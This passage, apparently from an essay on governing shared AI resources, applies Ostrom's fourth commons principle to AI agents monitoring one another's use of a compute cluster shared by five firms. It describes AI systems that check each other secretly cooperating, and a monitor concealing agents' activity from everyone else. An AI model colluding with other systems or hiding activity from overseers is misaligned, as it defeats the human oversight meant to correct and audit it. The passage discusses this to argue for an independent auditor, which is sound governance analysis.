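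Hammond and colleagues also raise a problem for human oversight. Some methods for keeping AI safe use one system to check or challenge another, and they may fail if the two cooperate in secret. This suggests a limit to Ostrom's fourth principle, that monitors should be members or answer to them. A monitor that answered only to the agents might protect their shared resource well and still conceal what they were doing from everyone else. The five firms could let their agents check one another's use of the cluster, but they would also need an auditor who answered to the firms and could read the same records.
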